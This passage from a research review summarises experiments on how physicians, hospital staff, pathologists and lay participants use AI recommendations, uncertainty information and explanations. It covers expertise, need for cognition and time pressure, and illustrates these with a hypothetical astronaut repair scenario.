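In hard cases, professionals might do better with several options than with one recommendation, because they know enough to choose between them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physicians had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

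The researchers first compared the AI's recommendations with the treatments that 6,928 past patients had received. Overall, the AI's choices were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors had the most use for a second opinion. These included cases where the reasonable treatments differed widely.

The experiment used six complex cases. Each physician saw one type of AI advice but decided one randomly chosen case without AI advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

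| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation made much better decisions than they would have by following it, often because they adjusted it. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a slightly different dose or combination in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI. However, they also chose the exact recommendation more often than they would have without AI, and this increase was not significantly larger for good recommendations than for poor ones.

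The single recommendation produced significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid. Its advantages over the options to consider (p = 0.14) and over no AI (p = 0.077) could be due to chance, but there is no sign that physicians decided better when they had more options to weigh. Most clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues wanted an AI to lay out the competing options in ambiguous cases, but the physicians who received them in this study did about as well as with no AI.

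One physician said of a near tie, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient. Of the seven participants who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case, five had seen a single recommendation. This is weak evidence for their suggestion, and the experiment varied the type of advice, not the depth of the reasons behind it. A list of options with a test to distinguish between them might have worked better.

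### Knowing the subject and understanding the uncertainty

Experts may also respond differently to a stated probability. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people recruited online to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw six possible names ranked by the AI, and half also saw the probability the AI gave to each.

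The probabilities raised accuracy from 52% to 57% but had no significant effect on average confidence. People who rated their knowledge of the subject more highly became less confident when they saw the probabilities. The researchers consider this drop in confidence appropriate, and the AI's first choice was wrong for 13 of the 32 photographs. By analogy, an experienced astronaut may take a displayed probability of 52% more seriously as a warning than a novice would.

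Seeing the probabilities improved accuracy more for plants (from 46% to 53%) than for animals (from 59% to 63%), and participants said they knew less about plants. Probabilities might help most where people know least, or there might just have been less to gain on animals, where people without the probabilities were already almost as accurate as the AI. Participants couldn't investigate further, so the experiment can't show whether the more knowledgeable people would have made good use of their doubts. The participants were also not professionals.

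Professional experience didn't stop participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* from misreading the uncertainty bands around staffing forecasts. Of the 16 hospital staff, 12 were ward managers or their assistants, who rated their scheduling experience at an average of 4.8 out of 5. When forecasts included uncertainty bands, an average of 96% of the days participants named as needing action were right. But when asked to name the days with the most uncertain forecasts of staff absence, they were right in only 25% of their answers. The first question was easier because the display highlighted the days that needed action.

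Adding the bands also lowered participants' confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change how well they answered the planning questions. Their expertise was in running a ward, which takes different knowledge from interpreting a prediction interval.

The same staff also assessed six AI suggestions for improving a shift plan with short reasons and six without. They accepted an average of 4.5 suggestions with reasons and 4.4 without, and were almost equally confident in both cases. Eye tracking showed that the reasons drew some of their attention from the plan to the AI's advice, reducing the share of viewing time they spent on the plan from 73% to 65%. Looking less at the plan would be harmful if it contained the evidence that a suggestion was wrong, just as the astronaut could miss a falling airflow reading while she studied the assistant's text. But the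 reasons were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and the study didn't measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions.

### Which prediction about experts the evidence favours

*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) directly compared novices and trained people who used Daphne, but on trust rather than decision quality. Twelve university students in a laboratory and 16 astronaut-like participants in HERA, NASA's ground habitat, answered the same questionnaire. The students' average trust score was 30.7. The trained participants scored 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked in groups of four.

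When both worked alone, the trained participants trusted Daphne 4.7 points less than the students did, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. The trained participants' own scores differed by almost as much between working alone and working in a group. Even a reliable difference in trust wouldn't show whether the trained participants or the students made better use of Daphne's explanations.

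The evidence from professionals weakly supports the prediction that experts need less detail. The critical care physicians improved on a bare recommendation by using what they already knew, and the hospital staff accepted about as many suggestions with reasons as without. None of these studies shows that longer explanations helped professionals reject more wrong advice. However, none of them gave novices and experts the same cases with brief and detailed explanations, which would test the prediction more directly.

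Experts need less detail, but it can still persuade them. Fluent text about X-rays still persuaded doctors, as did sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. It is therefore safer to give a trained astronaut a short pointer to the deciding evidence, such as "measure airflow at the outlet", than a long argument for the filter.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

People with the same training may differ in how willing they are to work through an explanation. Some people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Those who score highly on it might study a detailed explanation that others would skip.

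Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to each decide whether to approve eight loans. They compared having no AI, an AI without explanations, and an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. People with a high need for cognition did not differ significantly from those with a low one in accuracy or mental workload. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as the most important part of the display, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

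Earlier results on need for cognition conflict. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people high in this trait generally performed better when the design made them think before accepting advice. In another nutrition experiment, by Gajos and Mamykina, such people learned more from explanations shown without a recommendation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence in their maze experiment that the trait affected overreliance. The trait may therefore matter only when a design requires people to think for themselves, and designers have little reason yet to vary the depth of explanations based on it.

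A preference for clear explanations may not matter much either. Cau and Spano found that participants had more trouble understanding counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, yet these explanations improved overall accuracy. Workload was also lower when the AI was confident. If the same is true of spacecraft faults, uncertain diagnoses will take the astronaut more effort, whatever her temperament.

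### Deciding against the clock

A deadline can either increase or eliminate the value of an explanation. Suppose the cabin air stays safe for 25 minutes and replacing either part takes 20. If the astronaut starts with the filter, she has a 52% chance of finishing the right repair in time. If she spends one minute reading that an airflow measurement would show which part to replace, and two minutes taking it, she finishes the right repair after 23 minutes. If the explanation containing that advice takes four minutes to read, she finishes after 26 minutes, one minute too late. If the air stays safe for only 22 minutes, she doesn't have time to read even the one-minute explanation and measure the airflow, so her best option is to start on the filter at once.

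Reading time can vary a lot between types of explanation. In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, which had no comparable emergency, people took 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text.

Researchers have rarely varied the time limit and the amount of explanation in the same experiment. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator where the situation kept changing, and measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Index listings of the article give these aims and measures but not the results, so this report can't yet count the study as evidence for or against detailed explanations.

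Other experiments suggest that people in a hurry stick to whatever they saw or thought first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments with non-experts. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. A rushed astronaut might therefore follow the assistant if she reads its diagnosis first, but ignore it if she has already made up her mind.

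Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar effect among 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. They had only ten seconds for half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their reliance averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a significant difference.

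With the AI's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But one common genetic test depends on whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. By that standard, the AI led experts to correct a wrong judgment 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. Experts abandoned a right judgment equally often with and without the time limit (19 times each), but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth with it (by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without it). With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance.

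More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those with over 15 years' experience scored an estimated 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than those with under five, although only two participants had under five years' experience. This doesn't show that the more experienced experts were better at choosing when to rely on the AI. The AI gave an explanation with every estimate, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or harmed people in a hurry.

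Mastrianni and colleagues studied decisions made in conditions closer to an emergency. They asked 35 doctors and other trauma care providers whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants listened to a report lasting about a minute and a half, then had another 30 seconds to finish answering. In some cases, a display summarised the findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. In others, it also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

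Compared with no AI, the summary with a recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8 overall and by 2.2 in borderline cases. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant (p = 0.15), so this is only tentative evidence that providers in a hurry need clear advice more than organised information, especially when the case is uncertain.

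The timing of the answers also casts doubt on that reading. Participants chose some of their final answers before the report ended, when neither display had made a recommendation. Of those answers, 64% were right with the display that later made one and 55% with the summary alone. Both displays had given the same kind of information up to that point, so chance or differences between the cases may explain much of the apparent benefit.

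In about a third of the decisions for which the AI had a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared, so even an excellent explanation would have come too late.
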